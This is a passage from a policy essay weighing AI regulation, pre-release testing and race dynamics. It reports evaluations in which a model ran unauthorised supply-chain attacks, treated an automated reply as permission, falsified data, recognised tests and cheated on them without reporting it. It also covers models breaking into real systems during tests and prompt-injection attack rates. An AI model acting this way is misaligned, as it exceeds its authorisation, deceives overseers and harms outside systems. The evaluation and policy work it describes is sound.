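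The French rules are labour laws, and few frontier developers are likely to stay small to avoid a safety report. California's revenue threshold already exempts the start-ups that Perault worries about from the state's heaviest duties. The French evidence suggests that duties should increase gradually with size, so that no company faces a large new burden for hiring one more person or earning one more dollar.

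Some evidence also supports Ball's worry that liability discourages innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

### Regulators who serve the industry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and tend to get the kind that suits them. Suppose a licensing rule raises prices by $5 a year for each of 10 million customers and gives five established companies an extra $8 million each. The customers lose $50 million and the companies gain $40 million. But each company will pay a lobbyist to protect its $8 million, while no customer will hire one to save $5. Stigler pointed out that the board that licensed American airlines had not approved a new major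 carrier since it was created in 1938.

This can happen without bribery. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) mention companies that know more than their regulators, officials who move between government and industry, and the power to decide which issues a regulator considers. All of these are plausible in AI. The people best able to test a frontier model often work for its developer, have worked there or could earn much more there. If officials ask them to design the tests, the tests may resemble what the developer already does.

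There is some evidence that digital regulation has helped incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside services, such as advertising and visitor statistics, that more than 27,000 websites used around the time the GDPR took effect. In the first week, websites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They mostly kept the biggest providers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Across all services, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising.

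Stigler's argument is not necessarily a case for fewer rules, because a well-organised industry can also use its influence to prevent or remove rules that would protect everybody else. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which CFO Dive says lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, wants Congress to override state AI laws.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, calls compliance costs "trivial for trillion dollar companies". That is a good reason to doubt that modest rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI. But it also supports Stigler's argument, because a cost that is trivial for Google may not be for its next competitor. Exempting small developers and giving the regulator enough money to hire its own experts both help with this.

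### Rules that outlive their reason

A British law of 1865 required a person to walk in front of any self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag. Legislators had heavy steam engines in mind, but the requirement to walk ahead lasted until 1896 and by then also applied to the first petrol cars. Similarly, the American airline board protected a young industry from ruinous competition in the 1930s and was still restricting fares and routes forty years later, until Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978.

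AI is especially vulnerable to this because it changes quickly. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules can freeze early assumptions into law. For example, a threshold based on training compute rests on the assumption that the most capable models will keep requiring the most computing power to train.

But waiting can be just as hard to undo. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes the choice between acting early with incomplete information and acting when it may be too late to make much difference. A city that waits for traffic before planning its roads will have to knock down houses to build them. Legislators can reduce the risk of outdated rules by setting expiry dates or letting officials adjust technical details, although companies can then lobby those officials to weaken the rules.

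### The American internet

Thierer's main historical evidence for permissionless innovation is the commercial internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. The following year the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business. American companies came to dominate the internet. Thierer and Castillo O'Sullivan, in Communications of the ACM, attribute this partly to the permissive policy and say more cautious countries, particularly in Europe, lost talent to more open ones.

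Section 230 probably mattered for websites that depend on what their users post. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message partly because it moderated its message boards. A site with millions of reviews or videos could not have checked them all, so the ruling might have pushed it to stop moderating or close. It is much harder to say how far American policy explains the lead over Europe, because the United States also had far more venture capital, a huge market with one main language, and universities and companies that had worked on computer networks for decades with government money. Amazon, eBay and Yahoo were in business before the Framework appeared.

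Europe was also more permissive than the comparison implies. Its Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 bars member states from requiring websites to get approval before they start, and gives hosts some protection from liability for what their users post. The GDPR came much later, when American companies already dominated. People on both sides of the Atlantic could start a website without permission, so we cannot learn much from the different results about the effect of requiring permission.

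The 1990s policy is also in tension with Sacks's trust in lawsuits, since Section 230 helped internet companies by protecting them from being sued. Thierer and Castillo O'Sullivan recommend keeping and expanding such immunities, but also relying on courts to punish bad products. These recommendations are compatible if the immunity covers only what other people do with a product, but AI developers would then escape liability for much of the misuse that worries critics.

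People also disagree about whether the policy succeeded. Carvão and colleagues describe critics who blame the lack of social media regulation for poor mental health and damage to democracy. How much harm social media does is still disputed, but any harm should count in judging the policy, along with the profits of American technology companies.

### When rules help

Some rules make people more willing to buy. Since 1970, American law has limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. This cost banks money, but it probably made people in the 1990s more willing to type their card numbers into an unfamiliar website. Drug approval can similarly help a small company, since a doctor who has never heard of the company may still trust the FDA. If hospitals hesitate to use AI because they cannot judge it, a credible test could increase sales.

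Rules can also encourage invention directly. Patents are one example, and technical standards let small companies make parts that work with other companies' products. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found that innovation increased in American states after they made it harder to dismiss workers. Employees may take more risks on a new idea if their employer can't threaten to fire them once it works. Other researchers have found the opposite effect, or an effect on only some kinds of invention. A general claim that regulation helps or hurts innovation isn't of much use, because "regulation" covers too many different things.

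### What AI laws might cost

Most figures for the cost of AI laws are forecasts, not measurements of what companies have spent. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 AI law would eliminate 40,000 jobs and reduce the state's output by $7 billion. The institute made this projection before the law applied to anyone. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements of its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checks. The two estimates cover different laws and different kinds of cost.

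The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimates that preempting state AI laws, or overriding them with federal law, would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. He argues that conflicting state requirements would slow the adoption of AI, and counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

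About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would increase its use by 20%. Under these assumptions, contractors would become 3% more productive, and 3% of $1.3 trillion in professional services is $39 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. Wagener adds up the gains for each year and multiplies the total by 17.3%, the share of the economy that the federal government usually collects. But he credits preemption with the whole gain, which would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained.

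The extra revenue would be about $112 billion if preemption increased the gain by 20%, the figure Wagener uses for contractors, and about $11 billion if it increased the gain by 2%. He also doesn't subtract anything for fraud, discrimination or accidents that the state laws might have prevented.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. He assumed then that AI made workers 25% more productive, so the saving on contracts was larger, at $65 billion. But he used a different growth forecast and counted the same $120 billion gain every year, whereas in the later estimate the gain grows to $659 billion a year. Both times he attributed the entire gain to preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion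 is based on the association's own assumptions and is not an independent estimate. Wagener's calculation doesn't show how much fifty different sets of rules would cost, though the cost could well be high.

### Is it worth waiting?

A delay that causes losses can still be worthwhile if people learn something during it that prevents a worse loss. Economists have modelled whether to delay AI and reached different answers, mainly because they disagree about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

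Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A school system that has built its teaching around chatbots, for example, might struggle to remove them. In the model, an industry should switch only when:

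*this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it cannot*

In their example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If one is coming, it has about a 5% chance of happening in any given year, so the overall chance in the first year is 1%. After 20 years without a disaster, people put the chance that one is coming at about 8%. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch to the new technology first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

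Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, as a more fluent chatbot would write more convincing disinformation. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

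The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little reason to hurry. At the slower rate of improvement, no industry switches to the new technology for about the first 18 years under the formula. Real businesses already find AI useful for many tasks, so waiting would mean giving up more than it does in the example.

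The model's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say this is a simplification and early use might teach people something. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Even on their own assumptions, they support delaying AI in the most dangerous industries more than delaying the release of every model.

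Gans assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only when people use AI, and more reliably the more widely they use it. Suppose an AI has a 25% chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, it would bring in $100 billion if harmless and lose $300 billion if harmful. Adopting it everywhere in the first period gains nothing on average, because the expected gain and the expected loss are both $75 billion. But it reveals whether the AI is harmful. If it is, and people can stop using it, they avoid the second loss. Using it in only half the economy halves the possible gain and loss, but also leaves a 50% chance that any harm goes unnoticed.

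| Use of AI in the first period | Average result if people can stop using it | Average result if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Gain of $75 billion | Nothing |
| In half the economy | Gain of $38 billion | Gain of $19 billion |
| Nowhere | Nothing | Nothing |

If people can stop using AI later, they should try it everywhere at once. Gans shows that this can be right even when they expect to lose money in the first period, because the information they gain is worth the loss. If they cannot stop, a limited trial is better. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommended such small-scale experiments over a pause. In later work, he found that liability does better than prior restrictions "in many scenarios".

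Now suppose a laboratory can test for the harm before anyone adopts the AI. A perfect test would bring $75 billion even if adoption were irreversible, since people would use the AI in the second period only if it were safe. If adoption were irreversible, an imperfect test would beat the limited trial as long as it caught the harm more than a quarter of the time, but if adoption were reversible, no imperfect test would beat trying the AI everywhere. A regulator therefore needs to know both how often a test would catch the harm and whether people could undo adoption.

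AI models differ in whether tests can find their harms before release and whether their developers can withdraw them afterwards. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes ignored its limits, but it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after the public had used it. Gans expects laboratory tests to be worse at finding harms that depend on how people react, as in schools and on social media. Gans's argument for learning about harms through use is therefore much stronger for an office chatbot than for an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon and that its developer could not withdraw.

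### A six-month delay

Suppose a government can delay a new model for six months of testing, which costs the public $50 billion in lost benefits. Without the tests, the model has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible $2 trillion harm, so the expected harm is $100 billion. The delay is worth its cost only if testing removes more than half of the risk, reducing the chance of harm to below 2.5%.

The delay reduces the risk only if the tests find the danger and somebody acts on it. If the tests would find it 60% of the time, and the developer would correct it or withhold the model in 80% of those cases, the delay removes 48% of the risk. It would then prevent $48 billion of expected harm at a cost of $50 billion, so the cost slightly exceeds the benefit. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay would prevent even less harm.

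Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. In Penn Wharton's forecast, as CCIA uses it, the benefit of AI is $47 billion in 2026 and $659 billion in 2035. Losing half a year's benefit would cost about $24 billion in 2026 and $330 billion in 2035. Both figures are probably too high for delaying a single model, since people could keep using the previous one. As for the harm, the covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

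| Cost of delay | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Share of the risk that testing must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5% | $2 trillion | More than 50% |
| $50 billion | 10% | $2 trillion | More than 25% |
| $50 billion | 1% | $2 trillion | Delay cannot pay |
| $24 billion | 5% | $2 trillion | More than 24% |
| $330 billion | 5% | $2 trillion | Delay cannot pay |
| $50 billion | 5% | $16 trillion | More than about 6% |

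Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% and someone who thinks it is 10% can agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions about the delay. Neither can prove the other wrong from past cases, because no AI model has yet caused a disaster on this scale. The calculation also treats a certain loss of $100 billion and a 5% chance of losing $2 trillion as equally bad. People who buy fire insurance prefer the certain loss, and a government that shared their caution would accept a longer delay.

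## What safety testing before release can and cannot show

Delaying a release for testing is worthwhile only if the testers can find the danger. Critics of the tool position want the law to require such tests because a developer knows much more about its model than outsiders do. It knows how it trained the model, which earlier versions misbehaved and which tests it decided not to run. Buyers and bystanders mostly know only what the developer publishes. The developer is best placed to find faults, but it may earn more by releasing early, which gives it a reason not to look too hard.

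Testing by outsiders helps, but the developer usually decides what they can see and for how long. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of that model, describes one example. Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. It had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of its results with those of an even older model.

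### How an evaluation works

Testers first have to define a hazard precisely enough to look for it. "Could help hackers" is too vague, since a search engine can do that. Under OpenAI's safety policy, for example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

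The testers then choose tasks. Astra got a perfect score on a set of exercises about known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so the company wrote new exercises about 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Testers cannot responsibly ask a beginner to make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. A person who can answer these may still fail in a laboratory.

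Next, testers run the model, ideally both with and without safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do and tends to do, which matters if a criminal gets around the filters or steals the model. Testers learn more about what customers will experience when the safeguards are on.

A single success proves that a model can do something, but even a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more computing power. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. For this reason, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

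The testers compare the results with a threshold. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. Astra scored 56%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80% and Astra scored 63%. But it had refused to answer many questions, and counting each refusal as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure so that a model would not seem harmless merely because it declined to answer. By that method Astra exceeded three of four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High risk in biology, one level below Critical.

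Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The scores aren't enough to decide this, because nobody can work out from a 56% score on a virology test how many more people could make a dangerous virus. For Astra, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged that its safeguards were good enough.

Evaluation should continue after release, since customers will do things the testers did not think of. OpenAI runs an automated monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions when Astra uses other software, and the monitor can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

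### What testers found in Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. When it released the model, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more people who defend computer systems. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These steps support Huang's claim that developers can restrain themselves, because OpenAI applied its own policy at some cost to its business. They also show that a bad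 result does not have to lead to a ban.

AISI instead tested whether Astra would attack targets that nobody had authorised it to attack. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also ran the tests with the filters that normally block such attacks turned off.

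*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

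The wording of the instructions made a big difference. OpenAI reported in its system card, published before AISI's full results, that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The 12% rate is well below AISI's 29.2%, but the two figures may not cover the same scenarios or count the same actions, and AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. Neither figure establishes a general rate at which Astra attacks strangers.

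OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable impression of Astra. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises, like those that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, and planted a tempting target outside the task. Without safeguards, Sol made a serious attempt on the target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

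Astra therefore did better than its predecessor, Sol, in these tests and worse in AISI's. Both findings could be right. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and what Astra learned from it may carry over to some situations but not others. Astra is also more skilled, so it may finish attacks that Sol would have failed to complete. A regulator who had seen only one set of results would have been misled about the model.

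Three months after Astra's release, testers were still learning what it could do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December AISI announced that Astra had succeeded in every run it completed. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 attempts.

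The network had no human defenders, though, and a set-up error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Other tests remain difficult. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra left most of the company's medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category.

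### What no failures in 3,000 trials proves

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never does what they fear. Assume that the trials are independent of each other and representative of how people will use the model. If the model actually failed in 0.1% of uses, it would pass each trial with a probability of 0.999. The chance of passing all of them would be:

*0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%*

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 trials without a failure. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would do this about one time in 20, and a worse model would do it less often. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If people then use the model a billion times, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures.

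If a model passes all 3,000 trials in a safety test, its true failure rate could be zero. But the trials can't rule out a rate high enough to cause a million failures once the model is in wide use, though the true rate may well be lower than that.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
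| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm each failure does, since a million deleted databases among a billion answers would be a disaster, while hardly anyone would mind a million misspelt words. Running more trials also gets expensive when each one takes hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost about $504 million.

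Apollo's tests of Astra show that a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm false data would do, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.015%.

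The two assumptions are often wrong. If the 3,000 trials are slight variations on one question, they provide much less information than 3,000 different questions. The trials may also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its employees' coding tasks are a better guide to how Astra will behave inside the company than outside it.

Attackers don't use a model in a representative way either, because they keep changing their approach until something works. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. When the attacker had up to 15 attempts at each, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports similar progress in AISI's work up to December 2025. AISI's experts took several hours to find a general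 way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes earlier, but they could still get around the protections of every system they tested.

Unrepresentative trials can also make a model look worse than it is. Testers often choose situations where they expect trouble, as AISI did with its supply-chain test. A business that uses Astra with its safeguards on should therefore expect a far lower rate than 29.2%.

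### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. When Apollo tested the AI model Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

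A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects somebody to check its work, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain result. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake. But in some earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

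OpenAI tried to account for this problem in its coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the tests, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

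Tests are hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an agent in a closed-off test environment and tried to hide who was running the test. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators.

Models also cheat on tests. AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. A model that solves a hacking exercise by finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look may seem more capable than it is. Testers therefore have to study how the model got the answer, which takes much longer than adding up scores.

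### When good results fail in use

Epic, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the tool seemed accurate when Epic checked it against past cases, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

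The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In old records, such a prescription is a very good predictor of sepsis. But a doctor who prescribes these antibiotics already suspects sepsis and doesn't need the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also mention simpler oversights. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have. Google apparently released its Gemini image generator without testing it on historical figures. Neither failure was very serious, and tests before release could have caught both.

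The sepsis tool also needed testing in the hospitals that would use it. A hospital could have run it in the background for a few months, without showing doctors the predictions, and compared the predictions with what happened to the patients. Only a deployer can do this, because the result depends on its own patients and staff. A law that requires testing only of the developer's finished model would miss problems that arise where the model is used.

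Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to support their view that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, but hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness became known.

### When the test does the damage

Besides the incidents at OpenAI and AISI in July 2026, other tests have also harmed outsiders. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. The invented target of one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, so a model broke into the real one. In a statement about these tests, OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had also reported related incidents involving other laboratories' models.

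Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own security tests, Help Net Security reports. The cause was again a mistake that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. AISI also links to a Reuters report from August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

Testers learn more from realistic conditions, but these conditions also give a model more opportunity to do harm. After investigating its own incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model does not behave as expected. A law that requires tests of dangerous abilities should therefore set security standards for the laboratories that run them. A law that forced hundreds of inexperienced companies to run such tests themselves could cause more accidents than it prevented. Leaving the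 most dangerous tests to a few well-protected laboratories would be safer.

### Medicines, aircraft and accounts

Some officials in the Trump administration wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Governments have several other ways to make companies prove their claims, which differ mainly in who does the testing, who makes the decision and what happens if the product fails.

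| | Who tests? | Who decides? | What happens after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The manufacturer, in trials that the regulator can inspect | The regulator | The manufacturer reports serious side effects, and the regulator can require warnings or withdraw approval |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer, with checks by the regulator | The regulator | Investigators look for the cause, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type |
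| Company accounts | An outside auditor that the company pays | Investors decide whether to trust the company | Investors can sue, and regulators can punish the company and the auditor |
| Disclosure alone | The company | The company decides what to sell, and customers decide what to buy | Customers can leave, and courts can punish false claims |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and the outsiders it invited | OpenAI | OpenAI can restrict or withdraw the model, and victims can sue |

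Even for medicines, the manufacturer runs most of the trials. A government could therefore require approval for AI models without being better at testing them than their developers are, but it would need enough experts to notice a bad test.

Drug trials have the same statistical limit as AI tests. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a particular side effect, the drug could still cause it in one patient in 1,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because a longer trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug because they know their evidence is incomplete.

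The certification of Boeing's 737 Max shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies too much on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety checking. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 Max within days of the second crash, and American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020. An AI developer can similarly withdraw a model after release, unless it has published the model's weights.

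Auditors check a company's claims but do not decide whether it can stay in business. A similar arrangement for AI would suit people who want independent evidence without giving officials control over releases. However, auditors may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. An AI auditor would be more independent if someone other than the AI company chose it, or if it had a legal right to the information it needed.

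Approval also works best for products that change slowly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a regulator took six months to review each model, developers would often have a newer version ready before the review ended, and the delay would leave the public worse off.

### Is it too early for a law?

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues in the Washington Examiner that the United States should keep testing voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, has agreements with most frontier developers to evaluate models before launch. Londono thinks this arrangement gives the public some independent confirmation of developers' claims, without rigid rules that could stifle AI before anyone understands its benefits.

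Voluntary testing has produced useful results. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI's test attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product, but it did this testing on the version OpenAI had already released.

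Opponents of required tests can also point out that the methods are immature. OpenAI is retiring two of the three tests it used to judge whether a model had reached the Critical level in biology. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. AISI misjudged how long its hardest network would last, and says that finding kinds of failure that earlier models never showed is still "an urgent and open technical question". If a legislature had written particular tests and pass marks into law in January 2026, some would have been useless by December. Developers might also train their models to pass those tests, and customers might trust the resulting certificates too much.

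Supporters can reply that required reporting would help improve the testing methods. AISI based its supply-chain test on recent incidents, which it could not have done if everyone involved had kept quiet about them. A law could make developers report what they tested, how often they ran each test, whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and what went wrong after release. Researchers could then learn which tests predict problems after release.

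Drug regulation developed somewhat like this, with the requirement coming before detailed standards. The 1962 law called for "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but the FDA did not define these in detail until 1970. Peltzman's findings show that approval can become expensive, but a duty to report results does not by itself delay a release.

A duty to publish bad results could discourage developers from looking for them, as could rules based on dangerous abilities. The law would therefore have to name the hazards that every frontier developer must test for, and let an outsider choose at least some of the tests. It could leave the details to a body that can update them faster than a legislature can.

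The immaturity of testing is therefore a good reason not to set fixed pass marks, but a weak reason not to require developers to test and report. Londono also values tests before launch, but unlike the critics, he wants developers to be free to refuse them. CAISI has agreements with most frontier developers but not all, so those with the most to hide could refuse.

Critics who want to require approval as well as testing have to show that an official would make better decisions than the developer with the same imperfect evidence. An official has less reason to favour the developer's profits but usually knows less about the model. The case for approval is strongest for open-weight models that could help someone cause mass deaths, because nobody can correct a mistaken release. Even then, a test covers only the version the developer submits. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous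 material from the training data of open-weight biological models was an effective safeguard, but that someone else might undo it with further training.

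## Why competition makes restraint hard

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model may need months to fix it, and competitors can win its customers in that time. Critics of the tool position say any one company would therefore lose too much business by being cautious, however good its tests are. Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks expect customers and courts to penalize a company that carelessly rushes. A simple game shows what each side has to believe.

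### Two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have similar models almost ready. Each can spend six more months testing or ship early. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A ships early | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Two competing developers, A and B, can each test their product or ship it early. If B tests, A earns 4 by shipping early and 3 by testing. If B ships early, A earns 2 by shipping early and 1 by testing. So A should ship early whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 2 each, although both would have earned 3 by testing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its competitor will test still earns more by shipping early.

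Now suppose Zuckerberg is right that customers avoid a hastily released model, so a developer that ships early while the other tests earns only 2.5. Testing can then last once both are doing it, because neither gains by shipping early, but shipping early can last too, because a developer that tests alone earns 1 instead of 2. At these numbers, A should test only if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that B will too, so anything that lets A check on B would help. If enough disappointed customers switched to the more careful developer that it earned more than 2 by testing alone, both would test without needing to trust each other.

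A penalty can also change the original game. If a court or regulator takes 1.5 from any developer that ships early, the developer earns 2.5 when the other tests and 0.5 when the other ships early too. Testing earns more in both cases. Any penalty that averages more than 1 per offender would have this effect, so a fine of 3 is enough if half the offenders pay it, but not if only a quarter do.

Real developers also compete more than once. Suppose each developer tests until the other ships early, then ships early in every later round. The first to ship early gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so a developer should keep testing if there is always at least an even chance of another round. Cartels keep prices high in much the same way. The arrangement fails if one release could decide the contest, or if the developers can't tell whether the other has tested.

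The two camps therefore disagree mainly about the payoff to a developer that ships early while its competitor tests. Zuckerberg thinks it is less than 3, and the critics think it is more. Evidence can help settle this. But the table counts only the developers' profits, not any harm to outsiders.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

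*score = capability − safety*

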